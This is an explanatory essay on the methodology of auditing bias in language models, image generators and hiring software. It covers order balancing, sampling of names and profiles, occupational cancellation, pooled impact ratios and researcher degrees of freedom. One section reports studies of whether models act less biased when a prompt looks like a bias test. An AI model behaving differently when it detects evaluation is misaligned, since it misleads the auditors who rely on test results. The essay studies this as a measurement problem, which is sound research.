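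Both students in a pair had the same number of correct answers: 5, 10, 15 or 20. Below a perfect score, they got different questions right, so the model could have preferred one student because of those answers. Baldwin therefore used each pair of answer sheets four times, switching both the order of the names and which student had which sheet, so that neither the order nor the answers could favour one race overall. With 125 pairs at each score, this made 2,000 prompts.

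GPT-3.5 chose a student in 1,596 of the prompts and picked the Black student 66.5 percent of the time. GPT-4 declined to choose in 71.7 percent of the prompts. When it did choose, it picked the Black student 51.3 percent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. When both students had perfect scores, and therefore identical answers, GPT-4 declined every time, while GPT-3.5 still chose in 266 of 500 cases and usually picked the Black student.

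Because Baldwin balanced the order, position cannot explain GPT-3.5's preference. The names could still have conveyed something besides race, such as how common they are in the training text, a possibility Baldwin mentions. The result is also the opposite of Gao and colleagues' finding that a version of GPT-3.5 slightly favoured white names when screening job applicants. A preference that decides an award between equals may not carry over to a hiring decision about a single applicant.

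Balancing the order removes a false gap but can also make a real one look smaller. A model that follows position in 80 percent of prompts and picks the Black student in the rest would choose the Black student 60 percent of the time overall, even though it did so every time its choice depended on the names. A model that always picked the first student would choose the Black student 50 percent of the time and appear unbiased. Auditors therefore need to report how often the choice followed position, as well as how often it followed group.

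The treatment of non-answers also affects the result. Baldwin's percentages exclude them, but over all 2,000 prompts, GPT-3.5 chose the Black student 26.3 percentage points more often than the white one, and GPT-4 less than one point more often. The comparison between the models hardly changes, but GPT-4's result is based on only 567 choices, so it might have picked the Black student up to about 55 percent of the time in a much larger sample.

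Offering an explicit way to decline does not solve the problem. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), models compared pairs of summaries and could answer "Equal". With one version of the prompt, GPT-5-mini did so 17 percent of the time and DeepSeek V3.1 never did. Yet offering the option raised the share of DeepSeek's choices that went to the first summary from 75.6 to 84.5 percent. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), moving "unknown" up or down the list of options on a social bias test changed whether the model gave a definite answer on 7.8 percent of the questions.

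A forced answer can also look more prejudiced than the explanation that comes with it. *BiAxisBias* asked eight models to answer questions about stereotypes and explain each answer. In 31.2 percent of the responses, the model picked the stereotyped option but gave an explanation that did not endorse the stereotype. The opposite happened in only 3.0 percent. Some questions offered two people or two sentences with no "unknown" option, so a model could choose the stereotyped answer without agreeing with it. Three language models classified the explanations and were less reliable on difficult cases, where they matched the final human labels about 76 percent of the time.

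### Whether models behave better when they recognize a test

Developers train models to avoid obvious prejudice, and published bias tests probably appear in the training text. A model might therefore treat groups equally only when a prompt looks like a bias test. Baldwin noticed in early trials that GPT-3.5 was less likely to choose a winner, and more likely to comment that race was irrelevant, when the prompt stated the students' race.

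Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied how test-like wording affects models' pronouns. They gave six open models sentences such as "There is a person with long hair" and measured how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". Then they made the prompts look more like a test by adding an instruction to complete the description, mentioning gender, or doing both.

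To measure the change, they used half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

change = ½ Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|

Here g is the pronoun ("he", "she" or "they"), and P₁ and P₂ are its probabilities under the two wordings. If a model shifts from 70 percent "he", 20 percent "she" and 10 percent "they" to 30, 20 and 50 percent, then 40 percent of the probability has moved from "he" to "they", and the change is 0.4. The average change was about 0.5 for most of the models. The test-like prompts made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied by model.

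Some of this may come from the question itself. The researchers mentioned gender by asking the models to infer the person's gender or to name a "gendered pronoun", which differs from asking them to continue a description. In the multiple-choice prompts printed in the paper, only the version that asks for a pronoun includes "they" as an option, while the other includes "she". A model could choose "they" more often in the pronoun version even if it isn't sensitive to being tested.

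Gao and Kreiss also added the words "Gender Bias Test:" to the questions of an existing benchmark. The bias score of Flan-T5-xxl, an older Google model, fell from 0.80 to 0.19 on one set of questions, and the score of the smaller Flan-T5-large fell from 0.42 to −0.10. Without a neutral label for comparison, such as "Reading Test:", it is unclear how much of the change came from announcing a bias test and how much from adding any heading.

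The researchers do not conclude that the models knew they were being tested. A simpler explanation is that models reproduce the style of texts that resemble the prompt, and texts about gender bias use more neutral language. Either way, a score from an obvious test may not reflect how the model behaves elsewhere.

The equal splits in Lukk's transparent prompts may be another example. Lukk suggests that the models may have detected the audit, or may have reacted to prompts that resemble bias tests in their training data. A third possibility is that they split the money equally because the appeals were equally deserving. Lukk notes that the models rarely made equal splits when identical stories differed only in the cause of the need, and takes this as a sign that the behavior is specific to race and gender. But the cause of the need is relevant to how the money should be split, so this comparison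 doesn't show how the models treat irrelevant differences such as names. To separate the explanations, an auditor needs prompts that differ in an irrelevant detail unrelated to race or gender.

Vohra and Ravikiran included such prompts. In one set of rankings, four copies of an application carried names of the same race and gender and differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The researchers also made placebo prompts, which looked like the disguised ones but used names from a single group. Afterwards, in a new conversation, they showed each model the request it had received and asked what the request's purpose had been, either as a multiple-choice question with five options or as an open question.

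| Applications in the prompt | Difference between the applicants | Prompts with tied rankings | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Race | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical | Hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different | Race, disguised | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different | No group difference (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

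The models tied applicants who differed only in a hobby just as consistently as applicants who differed in race. This supports the view that they tie applicants because the applications are otherwise identical. But the models also called the hobby prompts fairness tests, so recognizing a test may also have affected the rankings. The experiment cannot separate these effects because the otherwise identical applications always appeared in prompts that looked like tests.

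The last two columns show that the answer depends heavily on how the auditor asks. Given five possible purposes, models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for 70 percent of the disguised prompts and 74 percent of the placebo prompts, which did not compare groups. The 70 percent therefore doesn't show that models usually recognize a disguised test. Listing that option probably led to many of these answers. When models described the purpose in their own words, they almost never mentioned fairness for either kind of prompt. Both questions came after the ranking, so neither shows whether a model recognized the test while ranking.

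Comparing the five models does not settle the question either. In the multiple-choice version, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 96 percent of single applications as fairness tests and showed essentially no racial gap in its hiring ratings, which fits the theory that recognition suppresses bias. But Kimi K3 identified 69 percent as tests and Claude Sonnet 5 identified 10 percent, and both showed the same small gap in favour of Black applicants, 0.04 standard deviations. When the researchers reran two models with reasoning switched on, the gap shrank from 0.075 to 0.009 points, while the rate of recognition hardly changed. This test was exploratory and had wide margins of error, but it suggests that a gap can shrink for reasons other than recognition.

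A more realistic prompt does not necessarily reveal prejudice against minorities either. In an experiment cited by Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details to hiring prompts, and gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates.

### Different procedures, different rankings of models

The wording of a question can also change which of two models looks more biased. For *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li collected 200 statements about stereotypes and asked eight models whether they agreed, using five equivalent questions such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The five answers were not all the same for 17.1 percent of model-statement pairs. Across wordings, the share of stereotypes a model endorsed varied by 5 percentage points for the most consistent model and 14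 for the least consistent.

Changing the task affected how the models ranked from least to most biased more than rewording did. The researchers turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of test, in the style of well-known benchmarks. One kind described a situation and asked which person a stereotyped description fitted. Another asked which of two sentences, one stereotyped and one not, was more natural. Nine of the 28 pairs of models changed places at least once, and in five of those pairs the reversal was too large to be explained by chance.

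The gap between GPT-5.4 and Llama 3 70B changes most between the two tests. GPT-5.4 chose the stereotyped answer 6.75 percentage points less often than Llama in the questions about situations, but 24 points more often in the comparison of sentences. A model can recognize a stereotyped sentence as more natural, meaning that people write it more often, and still avoid applying the stereotype to a person. The two tests may therefore measure different things, and neither is a correspondence audit.

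The researchers also worked out how an auditor limited to 200 answers per model should collect them. They used each model's average over 360 prompt templates as the reference. The templates varied the task, the tone, the model's assigned role and the person to whom the prompt attributed the stereotype. An audit that put all 200 statements into one randomly chosen template typically missed this average by 10.6 points. Spreading the 200 answers at random over all the templates cut the error to 1.9 points and reduced the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 20.6 to 4.8 percent.

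Broad coverage is better for estimating how a model behaves across many kinds of prompts. But the reference gives equal weight to 18 kinds that the researchers chose, and an employer's software may use only one of them. For that employer, an average over all 18 could hide a large gap in the one kind that affects its applicants.

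## Which people, prompts and outputs are sampled

An audit can find a false gap because the two groups' names went on different applications. This happened in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* when Vohra and Ravikiran reran some of their hiring ratings with two reworded instructions, to check that phrasing made no difference. Under one of them, Black applicants seemed to score 0.42 points lower than white applicants on the five-point scale, although they had scored slightly higher under the original instruction. The gap appeared because the Black names had ended up on weaker applications, not because the models had started rating Black applicants more harshly.

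### How the names went to the wrong applications

In the main experiment, the researchers put each of the 40 names on each of the 12 hiring applications, for 480 combinations. The wording test used only 120 of these, chosen by a fixed schedule. The schedule caused a problem because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4.

A simplified version shows why. The names are numbered 1 to 40, and their groups repeat in the order white, Black, Hispanic, Asian. A program goes down the lists of applications and names together, restarting each list when it reaches the end. Application 1 gets names 1, 13, 25, 37, 9 and so on. It gets only ten different names, all white, and application 2 gets only Black names. The real list may have been in a different order, but the same arithmetic restricted each application to certain names.

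The main experiment had already shown how good each application was. Under the original instruction, the applications that later carried Black names averaged 2.96 points and those that later carried white names averaged 3.39, a difference of 0.43 points. Under the two new instructions, the group averages differed by 0.42 and 0.43 points.

To correct the error, the researchers measured whether rewording the prompt changed the racial gap on the same applications. The apparent gap under the first wording had been −0.32 standard deviations, but the change on the same applications was only −0.01 for that wording and −0.02 for the other. The researchers also reassigned the names so that every application received an equal number from each group, and found changes of +0.01 and −0.01. With the reassigned names, Black names averaged 3.23 and white names 3.17 under the first wording, close to their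 averages under the original instruction.

Assigning the names at random would not have reliably fixed the problem with so few applications. Ratings in the test had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, presumably because some applications were much better than others. If a program had randomly given six applications to each of two races, the two sets would typically have differed in quality by about 0.6 points. Bertrand and Mullainathan could rely on random assignment because they sent thousands of résumés. An auditor testing a model can put every name on every application, so that the applications for each race don't differ in quality by chance.

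### Why more runs do not replace more names

A balanced audit can still mislead if it uses only a few names, since some names do better than others for reasons unrelated to race. For an audit in which every name appears on every profile, the uncertainty is approximately

variance of the gap = 2σ²(name)/n + 2σ²(run)/(n × profiles × runs)

where n is the number of names per group, σ(name) is the standard deviation of the names' own effects within a group, and σ(run) is the standard deviation of the outputs when the model receives the same prompt repeatedly. The factor of 2 is there because the gap compares two groups. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the gap that the auditor would find with every possible name.

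Suppose a model marks essays out of 100. Names have effects with a standard deviation of 0.5 marks, and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 5. An auditor uses 5 names per group, 20 essays and 50 runs of each combination. The names contribute 2 × 0.25/5 = 0.10 to the variance, and the runs contribute 2 × 25/5,000 = 0.01. The standard error is √0.11, or about 0.33 marks. The table compares this with other ways of spending the auditor's budget:

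| Names per group | Runs of each combination | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 500 | 100,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 50 | 20,000 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 25 | 10,000 | 0.24 |

Increasing the number of runs tenfold makes almost no difference, because the sample still contains the same five names. Doubling the number of names helps much more, even if the auditor halves the number of runs to compensate.

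The mistake is worse if the auditor treats the 10,000 answers as independent. The calculated standard error is then only 0.10, less than a third of the true value. More than half of such audits would report a statistically significant gap for a model that treats the groups equally on average across all names.

The formula leaves out differences in quality between essays, because each essay appears with names from both groups and its quality cancels out. But the effect of a name may vary from essay to essay. If the gap between groups has a standard deviation of one mark across essays, a sample of 20 essays adds 1/20, or 0.05, to the variance and raises the standard error to 0.40. Only more essays will reduce this added variance. The experiment with 361,000 résumés that VoxDev describes covered a wide range of profiles by assigning qualifications at random.

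The effect of names has to be estimated from the data, and the 0.5 in the example is only an assumption. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the name effects had a standard deviation of just 0.004, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Leaving out any one name or application changed no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations. More names would therefore have added little for the five models in that study.

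The effect of names can be hard to estimate because each name is used for only one race. With five names per combination of race and gender, a statistical model may not reliably separate a racial gap from chance differences between the names chosen. An earlier version of the researchers' ranking analysis attributed most of the variation to names, and its interval was five times wider than the one from their original sample, despite four times as much data. Their final ranking analysis treats each group of four applications as the unit, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of names. That probably matters little here, because the name effects were small.

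Repeated runs are still useful, especially when the output is longer than a number. Keita and colleagues had models list five suitable jobs for male and female versions of a résumé. In a check with eight résumés, they measured overlap by dividing the number of jobs on both lists by the number on either list. The overlap averaged 0.527 between the male and female versions and 0.517 between two runs of the same prompt, so the lists differed no more when the gender changed than when nothing did. Without the repeated runs, the 0.527 might have looked like evidence of considerable stereotyping.

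Eight résumés were too few for the same check to show whether the salary gap from names and pronouns favoured men or women. The estimated gap was $63 in men's favour, with an interval from $563 in women's favour to $729 in men's.

### How good the candidates are

The strength of the sampled profiles can affect even the direction of a gap. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman made this point in a 1993 critique of hiring audits that used actors, and the problem also affects audits that use written applications.

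Suppose an employer judges an applicant by the quality of the résumé, q, plus everything else that might matter, which varies around zero with standard deviation σ. The employer says yes if the total exceeds a bar, c. Then

P(yes) = Φ((q − c)/σ)

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, using the bell-shaped normal distribution.

Now suppose the bar is the same for both groups, but σ is 1 for applicants with white names and 1.5 for applicants with Black names, meaning the employer is less certain what a given résumé implies about a Black applicant.

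| Profiles in the audit | q − c | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | +9 points |
| Strong | +1 | 0.84 | 0.75 | −9 points |

If unseen factors vary more among Black applicants than among white applicants, a weak Black candidate is more likely than an equally weak white one to have factors good enough to pass, and a strong Black candidate is more likely than an equally strong white one to have factors bad enough to fail. An auditor who sampled weak profiles would therefore report a preference for Black applicants, while one who sampled strong profiles would report a preference for white applicants. An auditor who used equal numbers of both would find no gap.

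In Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no test, models shortlisted 56 percent of applications of mixed quality. Averaging across quality levels could hide gaps between groups, so separate estimates for each level would be informative.

David Neumark, another economist, proposed a correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) that requires profiles of different quality. The auditor first converts each success rate into a distance from the bar by reversing Φ. For white names, 0.16 and 0.84 become −1 and +1, so better qualifications move the applicant by 2 units. For Black names, 0.25 and 0.75 become −0.67 and +0.67, so better qualifications move the applicant by only 1.33 units.

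Neumark assumes that the employer values the better qualifications equally in both groups. The smaller move for Black names must then come from a larger σ, which is 2/1.33, or 1.5, times the σ for white names. Multiplying the distances for Black names by 1.5 gives −1 and +1, the same as for white names, so the method correctly shows that the bar is equal. If the employer had also set a higher bar for Black applicants, their rescaled distances would have been lower at both levels of quality.

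Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and still found discrimination against Black applicants. The experiment suited the method because it included stronger and weaker résumés. A stronger résumé helped white applicants more, which a larger σ for Black applicants would explain. Employers called back fewer than one applicant in ten, so most profiles were below the bar, where a larger σ raises the chance of a callback. The simple callback gap could therefore have understated the discrimination.

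But employers may also have given Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, or looked less carefully at their résumés. The correction assumes they did neither. An auditor can test this assumption by varying several qualifications separately. If it holds, the ratio between a qualification's effects in the two groups should be about the same for each qualification.

For human employers, σ stands for what the résumé leaves out, including their beliefs about how much members of a group vary. Its meaning for a language model is less obvious. At a temperature above zero, part of σ is the random choice of words. At temperature zero, σ could be variation from details that the auditor did not count as quality, such as layout, a hobby or a turn of phrase. More generally, σ describes how sharply the model's answers respond to qualifications. If a model relied less on qualifications when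 a name was unfamiliar, σ would be larger for those names.

An auditor of a model can run many profiles of graded quality and measure the success rate at each level directly, without assuming a bell curve. If only the name changed, the nine-point gap among strong candidates means that the model does reject more of them when they have Black names, even though it applies the same threshold to both groups. It would be a mistake to generalise that gap to weak candidates.

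### Opposite gaps in different occupations

The choice of occupations can have a similar effect. *Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* on November 16, 2026, asked language models both to write résumés and to screen them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models produced 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. That is 60 for each combination of model and occupation.

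Elass's *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024), the project's preregistration, describes three conditions. The model's input identifies the job seeker as a woman, identifies them as a man, or doesn't indicate gender. The third condition can show whether a gap comes from a penalty for one gender or a bonus for the other.

SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) quotes Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, on AI models that screen job candidates. The average gap between men's and women's scores across all occupations was close to zero, but the models gave lower scores to candidates whose gender was in the minority in an occupation. In the most segregated occupations, the difference was about 2.7 percent of the score. Where women make up less than a tenth of the workforce, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage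 points less likely to pass the first screening.

Suppose that women lose five points in every male-dominated occupation and gain five in every female-dominated one. An audit with equal numbers of each shows no gap. An audit in which four in five occupations are male-dominated shows a gap of three points against women, and one with the reverse mix shows a gap of three points in their favour. The model is the same in all three audits, and each result is correct only for that audit's mix of occupations.

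Carrasco Farré thinks this explains why earlier studies of gender bias contradicted each other. It probably explains some of the disagreement. For example, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found a slight preference for women among applicants for teaching jobs, where most workers are women. But this explanation cannot account for why audits disagree about race.

Other researchers have found the same pattern with different materials. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) built more than 14,000 CVs to represent the Mexican labour market, then changed only the name and the stated gender. CVs for truck-driving jobs scored higher when they presented the applicant as a man, while CVs for nursing or primary teaching scored higher when they presented the applicant as a woman.

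Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several mid-sized open models whether to call back an equally qualified man or woman for each of 332,044 real job advertisements. The models chose women less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in female-associated ones, but most of the models favoured men overall, especially for better-paid jobs.

In a 2024 seminar abstract for the *PNAS* project, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues at Bocconi University wrote that the models discriminated against women overall, most strongly in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. The published study found the same occupational pattern, but an average effect near zero. A different set of models or occupations could explain the change.

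Recommended pay need not follow the screening scores. Carrasco Farré reports an average difference of 1.6 percent in recommended pay, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The 2024 abstract had said that models consistently recommended lower pay for women. An auditor looking only at the average screening score would have missed the pay difference as well.

The résumés are another sample of outputs, and they differed by gender before screening. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81 percent of the time. A gap in the résumés' scores could therefore come from how the model writes about men and women or from how it judges them, and the researchers designed the experiment to separate these two causes. Bot Mutiny reports that the results varied by model, and that names and explicit statements of gender did not always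 produce the same pattern.

SMC España reports that instructing the models to be neutral changed almost nothing, while instructing them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent. That increase is far larger than the original gaps, and it would widen the gap in occupations where women were already ahead.

Carrasco Farré recommends auditing each occupation separately, which avoids cancellation but needs a lot of data. If half of the candidates pass and the auditor uses different résumés for men and women, detecting a 4.8-point gap with 80 percent probability takes about 1,700 résumés of each gender per occupation, or about 333,000 in total for 98 occupations. The auditor would need fewer résumés if each were submitted under both genders. Combining occupations with a similar share of women would also reduce the number, provided the auditor chooses the groups before seeing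 the results.

### Audits of real applicants

An audit of a hiring tool already in use samples the people who apply, who can differ in their qualifications and in the jobs they want. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applications went through the screening company pymetrics. Its applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a machine-learning model that is not a language model then recommends them or doesn't. The company used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so some positions shared a model.

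Over the whole dataset, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants, relative to white ones, was 0.90. American enforcement guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant, so the pooled ratio did not count as one.

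The researchers then calculated the ratio separately for each position. Among positions with enough data, 10.6 percent had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3 percent on Asian applicants, after a correction that held the false discovery rate to 5 percent. About 26 percent of applications from Black people and 15 percent of those from Asian people went to positions with an adverse impact on their group. Recommending both groups at the rate of the most successful group in each of those positions would have added about 41,000 recommendations.

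*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, explains the contrast with an imaginary tool. The tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, and the two patterns cancel in the average. The actual data look somewhat different, because only 0.5 percent of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare. It seems more likely that averaging in many positions with small gaps hid the minority with large ones.

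Pooling can also change the result because groups apply for different jobs. In these two invented cases, position A recommends more people than position B:

| Case | Group | Recommended at A | Recommended at B | Share applying to A | Recommended overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates at each position | White | 70% | 30% | 80% | 62% |
| Equal rates at each position | Black | 70% | 30% | 40% | 46% |
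| Lower Black rates at each position | White | 70% | 30% | 40% | 46% |
| Lower Black rates at each position | Black | 50% | 20% | 90% | 47% |

In the first case, the pooled impact ratio of 0.74 suggests a problem, although both groups are recommended at the same rate within each position. In the second, Black applicants are recommended at a lower rate for each position but at a slightly higher rate overall, because nearly all of them apply to the position with the higher recommendation rate.

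Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators to measure impact for each position. They point out that New York City's guidance on its audit law appears to merge data from several employers, which would allow both errors.

Calculating the ratio by position can exaggerate disparities, because it compares each group with whichever group did best, and in a small sample the best group is often partly lucky. Even white applicants had an average ratio of 0.96 across positions. The significance test and the correction remove much of this noise. But the test treats the best group as though the researchers had chosen it in advance, which makes false alarms somewhat more common than the nominal rate implies.

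Only about 40 percent of applicants reported their race, which adds to the uncertainty. The researchers expect that they undercounted the total adverse impact, partly because they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. That is reasonable for the total, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race perform differently from those who don't.

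None of this shows why the groups' results differed. The software uses only the game results, so a correspondence audit that changed only the name on an application would find no gap. The unequal results must come from how people played and how each model used their play. The company trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's current staff in a role from other people in its database. The games might measure skills that the job requires, or they might favour people who resemble the existing staff in ways that are irrelevant to the work.

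The researchers could not tell these apart because they had no independent measure of how well applicants could do the job. They acknowledge this, and note that adverse impact can be enough to start a legal investigation but does not in itself make an employer's conduct illegal. Stanford HAI goes further and says the tools "increase racial bias". Supporting that claim would require comparing the software with the hiring process employers would otherwise have used, and the paper makes no such comparison for racial disparities.

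### What to compare generated images with

An audit of generated images often compares the outputs with an outside figure rather than with outputs from a second group of prompts. For example, the auditor asks for pictures of a judge, counts the men and women, and compares the count with that figure. The size of the gap then depends on which figure the auditor picks.

A well-known early example is *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*, which the Bloomberg journalists Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass published in 2023. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, to make 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs and three categories related to crime. About 3 percent of the judges pictured were women, compared with 34 percent of American judges. About 70 percent of the fast-food workers pictured had darker skin, although about 70 percent of American fast-food workers are white.

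With 300 pictures of judges, chance cannot explain the difference between 3 and 34 percent. The use of American statistics is more debatable, because the prompts did not mention a country and people all over the world used the generator. The comparison for fast-food workers also compares skin tone in the pictures with race in the statistics. Many Hispanic Americans count as white in US labour statistics, but a classifier of skin tone might place them in the darker group. This makes the size of that gap hard to interpret, but the concern that the generator linked darker skin with low-paid work remains.

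Comparing pictures with the workforce also cannot show whether the generator made a stereotype worse or copied it from its training images. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Preethi Seshadri, Sameer Singh and Yanai Elazar compared the shares of men and women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of various occupations with the shares in training images whose captions mentioned the same occupations. The generator appeared to exaggerate the imbalance considerably.

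However, many of the captions stated a person's gender, whereas the researchers' prompts named only the occupation. Suppose 1,000 training images have captions that mention an engineer. Of these captions, 200 include the phrase "female engineer" and the other 800 do not mention gender. If 80 of those 800 images show women, then women appear in 28 percent of all the images but in only 10 percent of those with captions like the prompt. A generator that shows women 10 percent of the time would seem to exaggerate the imbalance by 18 points, even though it reproduces the proportion of women in the images whose captions match the prompt.

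When Seshadri and colleagues accounted for such differences, most of the apparent exaggeration disappeared. This result concerns where the imbalance came from, but someone who asks for a picture of an engineer will still rarely see a woman, whichever training images the auditor uses for comparison.

Image generators have changed a great deal since then, but auditors still have to choose what to compare the pictures with. Suppose an employer asks a generator to depict the ideal candidate for each of its job advertisements, and 70 percent of the pictures show men. That is 20 points above an equal split. If 70 percent of the people who do those jobs are men, the pictures match the workforce, and if 80 percent are, the pictures overrepresent women relative to the workforce. If the employer wants to know whether the pictures would discourage qualified women from applying, it might do better to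 compare them with the people qualified for each job, whose gender balance may differ from that of the current workforce.

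## How researchers' expectations shape the result

The people who choose the names, occupations and comparison figures for an audit usually have some idea of what it will find. Confirmation bias can therefore affect every stage of the audit. It is the tendency to look for, notice and remember evidence that supports what one already believes, and to question evidence that doesn't. Honest researchers can have it too, and those who ran the rap and classical test suspected it in their own work.

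### From the first prompt to the write-up

Researchers usually write the prompts used to test for bias. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 90 tests of bias in language models. In 66 percent, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves or used prompts that other researchers had written for an earlier paper. This is reasonable because researchers know the subject, but someone who expects a model to call Black men aggressive will write prompts about aggression and probably none about generosity. They may also keep revising a prompt until the expected gap between groups appears.

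An auditor's choice of when to stop collecting data can also shape the result. Suppose a model treats two groups equally, and an auditor checks the results after each of five equal batches, stopping as soon as the gap is statistically significant. The chance of a false alarm is then about 14 percent instead of 5 percent.

Researchers also choose which models and outcomes to report. In the review, 42 percent of the tests used a single model. Gao and colleagues measured gaps that ran in opposite directions in older and newer models, so a paper that covered only one of their fourteen models could have reported a gap in either direction, depending on the model. A study that measures callbacks, salaries and tone can likewise emphasize whichever outcome differed between groups.

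Someone then has to code the answers, for example by deciding whether a reply is dismissive. Coders tend to judge borderline replies the way they expected to, especially if nobody has defined a good answer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that 22 percent of the tests did not make clear how an ideal model would behave. In one test they discuss, the model fills in a country in a sentence about where pirates come from. The test counts a preference for Somalia over Austria as ethnic bias, but Austria has no coast, and it is hard to say what an unbiased model should answer.

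Finally, researchers' expectations can affect how they describe ambiguous results. Suppose Black applicants score two points lower, with a confidence interval from −5 to +1. The data are compatible with both a serious penalty and a slight advantage, but a researcher who expects bias can write that their scores "trended lower", while one who expects fairness can write that the audit "found no racial bias".

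### When researchers expect a fair model

A company testing its own product has a reason to hope for no gap between groups, and so does a researcher who thinks others exaggerate the problem. Either can get that result by choosing a task so easy that every applicant passes.

An auditor who already believes that a model is fair has little reason to run a large audit, and a small one can easily miss a real gap. Suppose a model passes about half of all applicants but passes Black applicants five percentage points less often. An auditor who submits 200 different applications for each group has only about a 17 percent chance of getting a statistically significant result, even though the gap could affect thousands of people.

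### The arithmetic of undisclosed choices

If a model treats two groups identically and a researcher runs 20 independent analyses at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If there is no real gap and a researcher runs 20 independent two-sided tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of finding at least one significant gap in the one direction the researcher would believe is about 40 percent. Analyses of the same data overlap, which usually lowers this chance. A reader who sees one significant result cannot tell whether it came from the only analysis or was picked from 20.

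Hiding a real gap takes fewer attempts than producing a false one. Suppose each analysis has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap, the usual target for a well-designed study. The chance that at least one of five independent analyses misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If there is no real gap, the chance that at least one of the five gives a false positive is 23 percent.

Language models make it easy to repeat an experiment many times. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists the choices a researcher can make, from the model version to the treatment of refusals, and shows their effect by running one test in 2,430 ways. The test measured anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that someone has just seen, and did not concern race. The 2,430 versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways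 of presenting it, five questions and two rules for handling outliers.

On this scale, 0 means the anchor had no effect and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchor did. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models scored from below 0, meaning their estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could select three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as proof that the finding was robust.

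The experiment shows how much a researcher could shift the result through selective choices, but it doesn't measure how much researchers usually do. Some of the range reflects real differences, since the true effect may vary across the nine models and five questions. Some of it is probably chance, because the extremes of 2,430 estimates will include unusual results. Racial gaps may also be more or less sensitive to such choices than anchoring is.

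In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers would reach wrong conclusions by accident. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They treated the conclusions from human labels as correct. With the best models, the conclusion was wrong for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and the errors were more often missed effects than false ones.

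Deliberate selection could produce far more errors than accident did. By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a researcher could find a false effect for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect, and hide 98.1 percent of the true effects. Accidental errors were most common where the p-value was close to 0.05, so some of the 31 percent are results that narrowly crossed that threshold rather than clear contradictions.

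### A dispute over race-based medicine

Coding answers is hardest when experts disagree about which one is right. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) asked four chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude) nine questions, five times each. Four physicians wrote the questions to check for discredited ideas about race, drawing partly on a 2016 study of false beliefs among medical trainees. Two physicians judged each answer, with a third to break ties.

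Every chatbot gave some answers that the physicians classed as debunked. In answers about lung capacity, the chatbots adjusted for race when the question mentioned a Black patient, but not otherwise. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race even when asked only how to calculate eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood.

The study does not measure a gap between groups. It compares itself to red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail and count any failure. That approach can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. A chatbot that failed in only 2 percent of its answers would have a 60 percent chance of failing at least once in 45 answers.

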